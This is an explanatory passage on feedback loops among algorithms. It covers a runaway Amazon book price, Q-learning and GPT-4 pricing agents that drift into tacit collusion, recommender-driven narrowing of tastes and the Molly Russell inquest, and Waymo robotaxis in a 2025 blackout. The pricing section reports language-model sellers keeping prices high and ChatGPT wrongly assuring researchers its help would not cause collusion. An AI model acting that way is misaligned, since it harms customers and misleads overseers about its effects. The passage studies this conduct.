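Ranges like Kohli's come from repeated runs of one model, so they don't account for the possibility that its rules are wrong. A fairer range would include rival models that fit the records equally well. Removing the trend followers from the three-trader market leaves the price at $98, but the single-owner version has no trend followers to remove, and its price still falls to $90. An investigator who has only the prices should report both figures until someone checks the accounts.

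## Pricing programs that react to each other

Trading programs can push a price far from its usual level for a few minutes. Programs that set shop prices react more slowly, but a feedback loop between them can run for weeks before anyone notices, or keep prices too high for years.

### A $23.7 million book about flies

In April 2011 Amazon listed 17 copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. The biologist Michael Eisen describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how a member of his lab came across the listing and how he himself found the cause by reloading the page for days.

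Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The loop gain is the product of the two factors:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Both prices therefore rose by about 27% a day. At that rate, the number of days from an ordinary price of $135 to the peak of $23,698,655.93 is

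ln(23,698,655.93 / 135) / ln(1.268) ≈ 51.

Nobody recorded the start of the climb, so 51 days is an estimate, but the prices Eisen did record fit the two rules closely. On his second day of watching, the more expensive copy reached $3,536,675.57. Applying the rules for eight more rounds gives $23,698,700, which is within $50 of the peak.

Neither rule is faulty on its own. Against a rival who always charged $50, profnath's program would have settled at $49.92 and bordeebook's at $63.53. Undercutting a rival by a few cents is ordinary. Eisen suspects that bordeebook charged 27% more because it did not own the book and planned to buy a copy elsewhere if a customer ordered one. He thinks it relied on its better ratings to attract buyers. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the price would have halved in about 200 rounds.

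A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb in both. If profnath's program had capped its price at $200, for example, bordeebook's price would have stopped at $254.12. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that many commercial pricing tools let sellers set such limits. An epidemiological model is useful here because the missing ceiling was a gap in the defences, and either seller could have closed it without understanding the loop. A linear model is less useful because every price in the sequence was a correct response to the one before.

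On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program then lowered its price to $134.97. The $23.7 million price was an obvious mistake, and both sellers had a reason to fix it. Programs can also settle on prices only moderately above the competitive level. Customers then pay more, but the error is hard to see, and the sellers profit from it and so have no reason to correct it.

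### How Q-learning sellers came to punish price cuts

When sellers keep prices high together, each is tempted to cut its price first and win customers from the others. Cartels usually deal with this by agreeing on a price and threatening anyone who undercuts it. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high together without an agreement.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs could do this. It simulated two sellers with similar products that cost 1 to make. If each seller chose its best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both sellers would charge about 1.92. The programs had none of this information and could not communicate.

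Each program used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. The table had a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the sellers could have charged in the previous round, and a column for each of the 15 prices the program could charge next. Each entry estimated the future profit from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting for less. After every round the program updated one entry. In the version that the researchers studied most closely, the formula was

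new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row).

For example, if the old estimate is 5.00, the round's profit is 0.30 and the best entry in the next row is 5.20, the new estimate is 5.036. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest entry in the row. They typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle.

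On average, the sellers earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make compared with competition. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and in most cases both prices were back at their old level after five to seven rounds.

The market's demand formula shows why such a cut does not pay. When both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 a round. A seller that cuts to 1.62 earns 0.355 in that round. If both then charge 1.54, as they roughly did in the experiment, each earns 0.250. One round of punishment therefore costs more than twice what the cut gained. During training, losses like this lower the table entries for price cuts until the entry for keeping the price high is the highest in its row. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money overall.

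Punishment requires programs to remember past prices and give weight to future profits. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of the last round's prices, or had them give little weight to the future, the programs made only modest extra profits. Adding sellers also reduced the extra profit, from 85% with two to 64% with three and 56% with four.

### Margins at German petrol stations

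The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each one set its prices. Most of the changes came around the time the software became widely available. Because stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, the researchers used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to account for this.

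Stations without a local competitor gained nothing from adopting a pricing program. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted one. In the working-paper version, Assad and co-authors put the increase at 28% for pairs of stations that had both adopted, and found no change where only one had. Since most of the pump price is cost, a 28% higher margin raises that price by much less than 28%.

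The effect depends on the combination of programs. If the software simply helped each station find a better price, stations without competitors should have gained too. So a regulator who tested the software at one station, against a rival that still set its prices by hand, would probably conclude that it was harmless.

But the study can't show whether the programs had learned anything, since their makers might have written rules that discouraged price cuts. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) lists other field studies with similar findings, including one that found signs of tacit collusion in sellers' repricing on Amazon. Fisher (2025), however, cites research in which landlords' pricing software made rents respond faster to market conditions, which can lower rents in a downturn. Some models also suggest that better forecasts tempt cartel members to cheat when they expect high demand.

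### Language models as sellers

Q-learning sellers learn too slowly for most real markets. One version needed an average of 850,000 rounds, which would take about eight years at five minutes a round. Language models need no such training, so Fish and colleagues put two sellers run by GPT-4 into the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each seller had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. It could see both sellers' past prices and leave notes for itself to use later, but it could not contact the other seller.

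Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions. One repeated that the goal was profit, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices settled above the competitive level under both, but they were substantially higher under the first and sometimes exceeded even the monopoly price. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the profit-focused instructions. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive price of 1.47.

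Tests of a single seller did not reveal the risk of collusion. As the only seller in the market, GPT-4 came close to the most profitable price within 100 rounds, as its owner would want. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no.

The notes provide some evidence about the cause. Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the seller's price by about 5% of the monopolist's markup over cost, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The notes therefore affected prices, but the effect of each implanted sentence was small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original notes mentioned price wars.

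Actual retaliation was mild. Under the profit-focused instructions, a 10-cent cut by one seller was associated with a cut of about one cent by the other in the next round. When the researchers gave the two sellers different instructions, only one seller's instructions mentioned that lower prices increase sales volume. That seller charged less and earned more than its rival. The high prices may therefore have depended more on the expectation of a price war than on the likelihood of one. However, average responses to everyday price changes could hide a harsher response to a large cut.

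### Strategy, mistake or experimental design

Economists disagree about what these experiments found. Calvano and colleagues hold that the programs learned a strategy in which the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Others think the programs failed to learn that they could have earned more by undercutting. A third group attributes the high prices mostly to the experimenters' choices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, challenged the reading that the programs use a strategy to deter undercutting. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the 2020 market, then switched learning off and tested them. The high prices and the price war after a forced cut both appeared again. But when the researchers forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. This response has no obvious use in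 deterring undercutting.

In 914 pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 possible situations. A return to high prices after a cut is therefore not evidence of a response to cheating, because the sellers return after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen nearly the same thing in 92% of their sessions, but took it as evidence that the programs had learned to resume cooperation.

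Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best possible plan against each seller's fixed table. A single cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study, but the best plan raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs that they trained using the original study's stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4%. The punishment deterred a simple price cut but not a well-planned one, and prices stayed high because neither program had ever tried such a plan.

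High prices can also arise with no punishment at all. Suppose that a seller's daily sales are

40 − 10p + 8r,

where p is its own price and r its rival's, and that the goods cost nothing to supply. Competition would lead both sellers to charge $3.33. Now suppose that each seller's program ignores the rival and estimates demand only from its own past prices. If the two prices have happened to rise and fall together, a $1 increase seems to cost 2 sales instead of 10, and the program calculates that the best price is $10. A monopolist who owned both firms would choose the same price. Either seller could increase its daily profit from $200 to $360 by cutting to $6, but its program predicts that this would lower the profit to $168.

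The figures are invented, but *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) found that simple programs of this general kind can systematically set high prices without learning to make threats. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a related comparison, in which programs that had information on what every possible price would have earned reached competitive prices, while programs that had only the result of the price they charged reached higher ones.

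Whether pricing programs collude also depends on how the experiment is designed. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews studies in which collusion broke down when programs met new opponents, or when the prices they tried at random tended to be low. Calvano and colleagues had found that swapping the programs' partners cut the extra profit from 85% to about 20%, although it recovered as the new pairs learned.

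Even the number of available prices can change the result. Calvano and colleagues found that with 100 prices instead of 15, sellers still earned 70% of the monopolist's extra profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who used a different training schedule, found that with 100 options, prices rose only 24% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Under the market's demand formula, that gives sellers about 37% of the extra profit.

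The strategy reading has also gained some support. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studied more advanced programs that, in some runs, reached collusive prices much faster than Q-learning did. In those runs, each seller's strategy was the best response to the other's, so neither could have earned more by changing its strategy alone.

The evidence now favours a failure to learn as the explanation for the high prices in the original Q-learning experiment. The punishment is real but incomplete, and the experimenters' choices strongly affect how high prices go. This conclusion may not extend to other programs, because language models' training includes information about price wars and the German stations' software is not public. High prices are no less harmful to customers if they result from a failure to learn, but their cause affects which remedies would work.

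### A law that looks for an agreement

*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points out that competition law in many jurisdictions prohibits only explicit agreements on prices. Investigators therefore look for a meeting, message or contract that led to the high prices, much as they would look for a root cause under a linear accident model. This approach suits a cartel whose managers met in person, but not two programs that adjusted to each other over thousands of rounds, because there was no first event.

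However, the law has good reason to focus on agreements. A seller that watches a rival's price and responds to it is doing what competition requires. If a court prohibited the response, it would have to tell the seller how to set prices instead. Calvano and colleagues cite the difficulty of devising remedies as one reason the law has been lenient towards tacit collusion.

One proposal is for authorities to demand firms' pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which was never possible with human managers. The German evidence implies that such tests should include the programs of all the main competitors together. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* warns that the tests could still miss collusion if the authority does not know the sellers' costs. In the Q-learning market, a price of 1.78 is far above the competitive level for sellers whose costs are 1,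 but it would be exactly the competitive price if their costs were 1.35.

Another remedy is to change which programs compete with each other, for instance by making it easier for new sellers to enter. When Calvano and colleagues let a firm enter and leave the market at random, the extra profit fell below 60%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso expect any change of partners to destroy coordination at first, but programs that continue to learn can rebuild it, so an authority would have to keep the market changing.

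Enforcers have begun to pay attention to pricing software. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior criminal antitrust official at the US Justice Department, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", as Fish and colleagues report. The following month, Californian drivers filed a proposed class action alleging that petrol station operators, including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP, used an AI pricing tool to inflate prices, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026). Competitors that knowingly use the same tool are easier to pursue than competitors with separate programs, because their choice of the tool can itself look like an agreement.

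European rules may now let a competition authority start from how firms behave as a group. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an article by AI-assisted staff, reports that the European Commission adopted new guidelines on 3 September 2026. Under these guidelines, shared pricing algorithms can support a finding of collective dominance, which means that several firms together hold a dominant position. But the guidelines deal with conduct that shuts out rivals, not with high prices as such, and the sellers in the Q-learning experiments ran separate programs that shared only the prices they could see.

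## Feedback between recommender systems and their users

A recommender system is software that picks the videos, posts or products a person sees next. It forms a loop with that person, whereas the two booksellers' loop consisted entirely of programs. A loop that changes someone's tastes produces no sign as obvious as the booksellers' $23.7 million price, and researchers disagree about how much harm it does.

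### One trip round the loop

1. The system estimates how likely the user is to click on each available item, and shows the items with the highest estimates.
2. The user chooses among the items on the screen. She can't choose one she never sees.
3. The system records her choices.
4. Engineers retrain the system's model on these records, so the new model learns her tastes partly from the old model's selections.
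5. What she has seen may also change her tastes.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, concentrate on the last step. In their simplest model, μ(t) is the user's interest in an item after the system has shown it t times, and

μ(t+1) = (1 + k) · μ(t) + b.

The loop gain is 1 + k. If k is positive, each showing increases the user's interest, which grows without limit. If k is slightly negative, her interest settles at a fixed level.

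Suppose a user likes cooking videos slightly more than running videos, with interests of 1.00 and 0.98. Each showing raises her interest in that topic by 5%, so k is 0.05 and b is zero. The system knows her interests exactly and always shows the topic she likes more. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−μ), turns interest into the chance of a click:

| Round | Interest in cooking | Chance of a click | Interest in running | Chance of a click |
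|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 73.1% | 0.98 | 72.7% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 83.6% | 0.98 | 72.7% |
| 20 | 2.65 | 93.4% | 0.98 | 72.7% |

A lead of 0.4 percentage points has grown to more than 20. The system's predictions were right in every round, so an engineer comparing predicted clicks with actual ones would have found no error. If the system had alternated between the two topics, both would have been between 83% and 84% after 20 rounds.

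The outcome depends on the user as much as on the program. If her interest in a topic fell by 5% each time she saw it, the same program would show cooking once, switch to running because she now preferred it, and keep alternating between the two.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated several recommender systems that each showed a user five items at a time from a set of 100. The user's interest in an item rose when she clicked on it and fell when she ignored it. Every system except one that chose at random soon narrowed to the same few items. A system with perfect information about the user's interests narrowed faster than two that had to learn them by trial and error. The system that narrowed fastest had information on which items would most reinforce the user's interest, and it also collected the most clicks in the long run.

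Adding small random errors to the system with perfect knowledge sped up the drift, because the errors led it to show items that reinforced her interest more strongly. Larger errors slowed the drift. The most effective remedies were to keep showing items at random and to keep adding new ones, so that the system never had to show any item indefinitely. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a recommender can only speed up or slow down a drift that depends on how the user responds. They did not measure how real users respond, and their model leaves out users' influence on each other.

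### Narrowing without any change in taste

In an earlier simulation, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) found that retraining can narrow what people watch even if their tastes never change (*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*). They gave 100 simulated users fixed preferences and let each pick one item per round. Users relied on their own preferences but favoured items near the top of the list.

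The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two people who have each watched ten films, five of them the same, score 5/15, or a third. The researchers compared these scores with those under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences.

Training a system only once briefly made users more alike than they were under the ideal recommender, but their similarity then returned to the ideal recommender's level. Retraining the system every round on the choices it had influenced made users increasingly alike, with no matching gain in benefit. Users who benefited least had generally converged most on their nearest neighbour.

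Tests on recorded clicks may not reveal this problem. Chaney and colleagues point out that data collected under one recommender favours similar recommenders, so a developer who uses it to compare designs may choose one that repeats the old system's selections.

### Separating the viewer from the recommender

Someone who watches many far-right videos on YouTube may have followed the site's recommendations or looked for the videos on purpose. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to distinguish these two causes in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of a large panel of Americans. Of these, 32 came from centrist viewers and 93 from viewers of far-right content.

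For each history, four accounts watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always watched the top video in the sidebar, one watched a random video from the sidebar and one watched a random video from the homepage.

The accounts that followed the recommender watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those the real users watched. If the recommender were pushing people towards extremes, the videos should have been more partisan. The gap was small for centrists and widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content.

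In another experiment, accounts watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, although a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

This is good evidence that YouTube was not steering desktop viewers towards extremes in early 2023. It doesn't apply to the period before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations to reduce the viewing of "borderline" content. It is also weaker evidence about the whole feedback loop, because the method treats tastes that earlier recommendations helped to form as the viewer's own. In the cooking example, an account copying the user and an account following the recommender would both watch only cooking videos. The method would find no difference between them, and would therefore attribute the narrowing to the user.

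Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning recommendations at random. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that did this with nearly 9,000 participants on a site built to resemble YouTube. More partisan recommendations did not detectably polarise participants' attitudes. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

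Such a test could easily miss a slow feedback loop. If each video raised interest in its topic by 0.1%, five videos in one sitting would raise it by 0.5%, which no survey would detect, but five a day for a year would multiply it by about six. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), an earlier version of the study, acknowledges practical limits to the effect sizes that academic experiments can detect.

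### Changing the feeds of real users

Field experiments last longer and use people's own feeds. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. According to the summary in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), polarisation did not change when the researchers restored a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources.

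Later researchers worked without the platforms' help by using browser extensions that rearrange a feed before the user sees it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind with 1,256 participants on X over ten days of the 2024 US campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down the feed.

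One outcome was affective polarisation, measured by how people felt towards the opposing party. The effect was 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought this finding might reconcile the mixed evidence, because earlier experiments had mostly changed the ideology of posts, while this one targeted animosity.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger test, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. They assigned each person to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, for example, or added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This change is small, but it equals about two and a half years of the gap's growth, which has been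 about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. They found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

These experiments changed the feeds of only scattered individuals. A participant's friends still saw the old feed, and people who wrote angry posts could still gain the same audience. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, notes that a new feed algorithm also alters how people interact with each other. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, but their experiment could not test this.

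### Effects that remain after the algorithm is off

The Meta experiments mostly tested the effect of removing something from the feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning the algorithmic feed on and turning it off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before.

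Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Switching it off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed produced no comparable change in the opposite direction. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation.

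Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and kept following them after it was switched off. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those the researchers switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

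If removing a recommender changes nothing, an investigator therefore cannot conclude that it contributed nothing. Removing the trend followers from a simulated market before the crash shows what they contributed, but switching off a feed that someone has used for years comes too late to show what the feed contributed. However, the two groups of users may also have differed from the start, because people who choose a chronological feed are a minority and may react differently to an algorithm.

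### A divided network of simulated users

Some researchers doubt that the ranking algorithm is the main problem. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes an agent-based simulation of a social network with 500 users, each played by a language model with a persona based on a US election survey. Users could post, repost and follow each other.

The network soon split along party lines. On average, about 92% of links joined users in the same group, which corresponds to −0.84 on an index that subtracts the number of links within groups from the number between groups and divides by the total. The top tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers than others.

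Larooij and Törnberg say that this happened without recommendation algorithms, but their basic version contained a simple one. Half of each user's timeline was posts from strangers, and the program favoured posts that other users had reposted. A version that showed those posts in chronological order provides better evidence. Attention became much more equal, and the most popular user's followers fell from about 203 to 56, but the party divide remained and the link between extreme views and influence grew stronger.

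They attribute this to a different loop, in which people repost what provokes them, their followers see who wrote the original and may follow that writer too, and the new links determine what everyone sees next. Ranking posts for empathy and reasoning helped most, but still left about 87% of links within groups and concentrated attention on fewer posts.

The simulation measures who follows whom, not whether anyone's opinions changed. The language models may also exaggerate how partisan people are, although the pattern appeared with three different models. Such simulations may be more useful for choosing what to test on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses them this way. Tests on live platforms are expensive, and companies increasingly restrict access.

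### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Researchers can report averages without deciding individual cases, but a coroner in London had to decide what recommendations had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. She died from an act of self-harm in November 2017. In her last six months, she saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram, and 2,100 of them concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, according to The Star's *Bereaved UK father criticises social media firms' response to tragedy* (2023). Those 2,100 posts were about 13% of the total, or more than 11 a day.

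Leigh Day, solicitors for Molly Russell's family, published coroner Andrew Walker's findings in *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022). Walker found that Molly had already become depressed and that this had worsened into a depressive illness. He also found that algorithms had led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some "selected and provided without Molly requesting them". He concluded that such material had probably harmed Molly's mental state and had played a "more than minimal" part in her death.

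The coroner did not conclude that Molly would have lived if she had seen a different feed, or divide responsibility between the recommendations and what she looked for herself. The 2,100 posts could not settle that division, because they were posts she responded to, whether she had searched for them or Instagram had put them in front of her. Meta, which owns Instagram, also supplied more than 1,200 of the posts late, less than a month before the inquest began.

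Pinterest's representative admitted the site had not been safe when Molly used it. Meta's representative said the material Molly had viewed was safe, but conceded two posts shown at the inquest had broken Instagram's rules.

The finding is compatible with the small average effects in the experiments. If a feed seriously harmed one user in a thousand, an experiment with 9,000 participants would include about nine such people, and their answers would hardly change the average. The experiments on polarisation also used adults and measured political attitudes, so they provide little evidence about how a feed affects a child with depression.

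### Harms without a date

A linear account needs an event from which to trace causes backwards. Molly died on a known date, but the harm the coroner described built up over months, and no single post or recommendation clearly began it. Polarisation lacks even a final event. In the cooking example, an investigator could choose round 0 as the starting point, because the system first preferred cooking then, but that preference was correct and made almost no difference at the time.

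An epidemiological account fits most of what the coroner recommended. In October 2022 he sent a report on preventing future deaths to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter, as Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022) records. Wilkins (2022), in *UK Coroner orders major online platform to provide to his court*, lists the report's six concerns. Five describe missing defences:

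- Platforms did not separate adults from children.
- They did not check ages at sign-up.
- They did not match content to the user's age.
- Parents could not see or control what a child viewed.
- Parents could not link a child's account to their own for monitoring.

A company could install these defences without understanding the feedback loop, and they could have kept much of the material from a 14-year-old, but they would not protect a depressed 19-year-old.

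The sixth concern was the use of algorithms to provide content, and a systemic account has most to add here. A low mood affects which posts a person responds to, the responses affect what the system shows next, and those posts can lower the mood further. An investigator can follow this loop without identifying a first event, but she still has to decide what counts as a loss. She can't decide this from the size of the drift, because the same number of passes through the loop may leave one user devoted to cooking and another in despair.

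Another difficulty is that the user is part of the loop but has no specification, so an investigator can't say that she failed to meet one. It is better to ask which users the designers should have expected than to treat her as the cause because she did the clicking, or to ignore her part altogether. The coroner described depression as common among children of Molly's age, so the designers of a platform that admits teenagers should expect some of them to be depressed, just as the Mars lander's engineers should have expected false signals from its legs.

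### Is the engagement target a faulty part?

Many critics think the objective was a faulty part all along. Platforms rank posts largely by the clicks, comments and minutes of attention they are likely to produce, and Stray and colleagues cite research showing that sensational, toxic and hostile posts attract more of these. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested the mechanism with hundreds of people, using rankings that responded to their behavior. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the system that collected the most clicks also caused the fastest drift.

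Other researchers emphasise different causes, with Hosseinmardi and colleagues pointing to what viewers already want and Larooij and Törnberg to how networks grow. The six-month field experiment only partly supports the claim that engagement and social benefit conflict. The alternative rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit by a fraction of a minute a day, as the claim predicts. But they increased time on X by about a third of a minute a day, so the two do not always conflict.

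Under the rule for separating failed parts from failed interactions, a ranking program that maximises engagement as its builders intended has not failed. Two posts did break Instagram's own rules, but nobody showed that removing them would have saved Molly. Critics of the engagement objective are in effect saying, reasonably, that the requirement was wrong. That problem is closer to the sentence missing from the lander's requirements than to the server Knight Capital missed when it updated its software.

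The evidence suggests that the objective is one of several causes. Changing it would probably help, particularly for people whose illness makes harmful material hard to ignore. But users would still follow the same accounts, and retraining could still narrow what they see. Designers would also need to limit how much distressing material the system can send to one person, and to check how users are doing by some measure other than clicks.

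## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut: a functional resonance analysis

During a power cut on 20 December 2025, feedback between driverless taxis, their remote staff and the surrounding traffic blocked junctions in San Francisco within hours. The taxis belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. They mostly behaved as their designers intended, so the case suits FRAM, Hollnagel's method for tracing how ordinary variations can combine to do harm.

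### From dark signals to blocked junctions

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement published three days later, explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests spiked, replies slowed, and halted cars added to the congestion.

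According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff answer requests, and the car's software can reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, that some traffic signals were dark from noon but its cars had no notable trouble at first. At about 3 p.m. it began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. Requests rose far above usual at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

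Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some news reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. At a minimum of two minutes each, the stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. The total could be far higher, but Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

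*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the phone to Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. The agency says its records miss many incidents and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

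The two accounts differ on when the trouble began. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it. Dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m., two hours before the surge that Waymo describes. The backlog of requests therefore explains the evening better than the afternoon. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks. This could have cut some cars off from remote staff, though Waymo's filing does not give it as a cause.

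### Step one: describe the functions

Hollnagel (2018) sets out four steps in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*. The analyst describes the functions, works out how each one varies, looks for ways the variations could combine, and recommends how to manage them. A function is whatever has to happen to produce a certain result, whether a person, an organisation or a machine does it. Hollnagel advises starting with about four to six main functions and adding detail later.

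Six are enough for a first model of the blackout:

- to check a dark junction
- to answer a car's request
- to drive through the junction
- to answer the emergency hotline
- to remove a stuck car
- to decide whether to suspend the service

The analyst then describes each function under six headings, called aspects. For two of the functions, they might look like this:

| Aspect | Meaning | To answer a car's request | To drive through the junction |
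|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | A request from a car | The car's turn to cross |
| Output | What it produces | Confirmation or other advice | A junction free for the next vehicle |
| Precondition | What must be true first | The car has a data connection | The software is confident, or staff have confirmed |
| Resource | What it needs while it runs | Remote staff on duty | Road space beyond the junction |
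| Control | What guides or limits it | Rules on which request comes first | The four-way-stop rule |
| Time | Time limits that affect it | How long the car can wait before it blocks others | Gaps in the cross traffic |

Two functions are coupled if the output of one supplies an aspect of the other. The staff's confirmation is an output of the first function in the table and a precondition of the second. A free junction is an output of the second function and provides road space that the next car, an ambulance or a recovery truck needs. Through these couplings, a late reply to one car can delay an ambulance crew that has no contact with the remote staff.

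*Implementing structured follow-up of neonatal and paediatric patients*, a FRAM study of three university hospitals, stresses that couplings are possible relationships and do not describe a particular situation. The analyst therefore uses one model for both noon and 5 p.m. and asks which couplings mattered at each time.

This model relies on public documents, so it may reflect how Waymo's staff are supposed to work more than how they actually work, which is what FRAM is meant to capture. *Participatory design of an improvement intervention*, a study of how family doctors and other primary care staff handle possible sepsis, used interviews and documents to build its model and a workshop to agree on improvements. An investigator of the blackout would need similar access to remote staff, recovery crews and dispatchers.

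### Step two: find the ordinary variation

For each function, the analyst asks whether the output tends to come early, on time, late or not at all, and how precise it is. Hollnagel expects some variation in every function, because people have to improvise.

Waymo says its remote staff usually reply promptly, but many simultaneous requests slow them down. Their advice also varies in quality. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation's finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

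The cars' checks can also be too cautious, with a car requesting confirmation when it could safely have gone. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

The emergency hotline had been slow before. On 8 June 2025 dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted. An analyst collecting examples of normal variation would have found this warning six months before the blackout.

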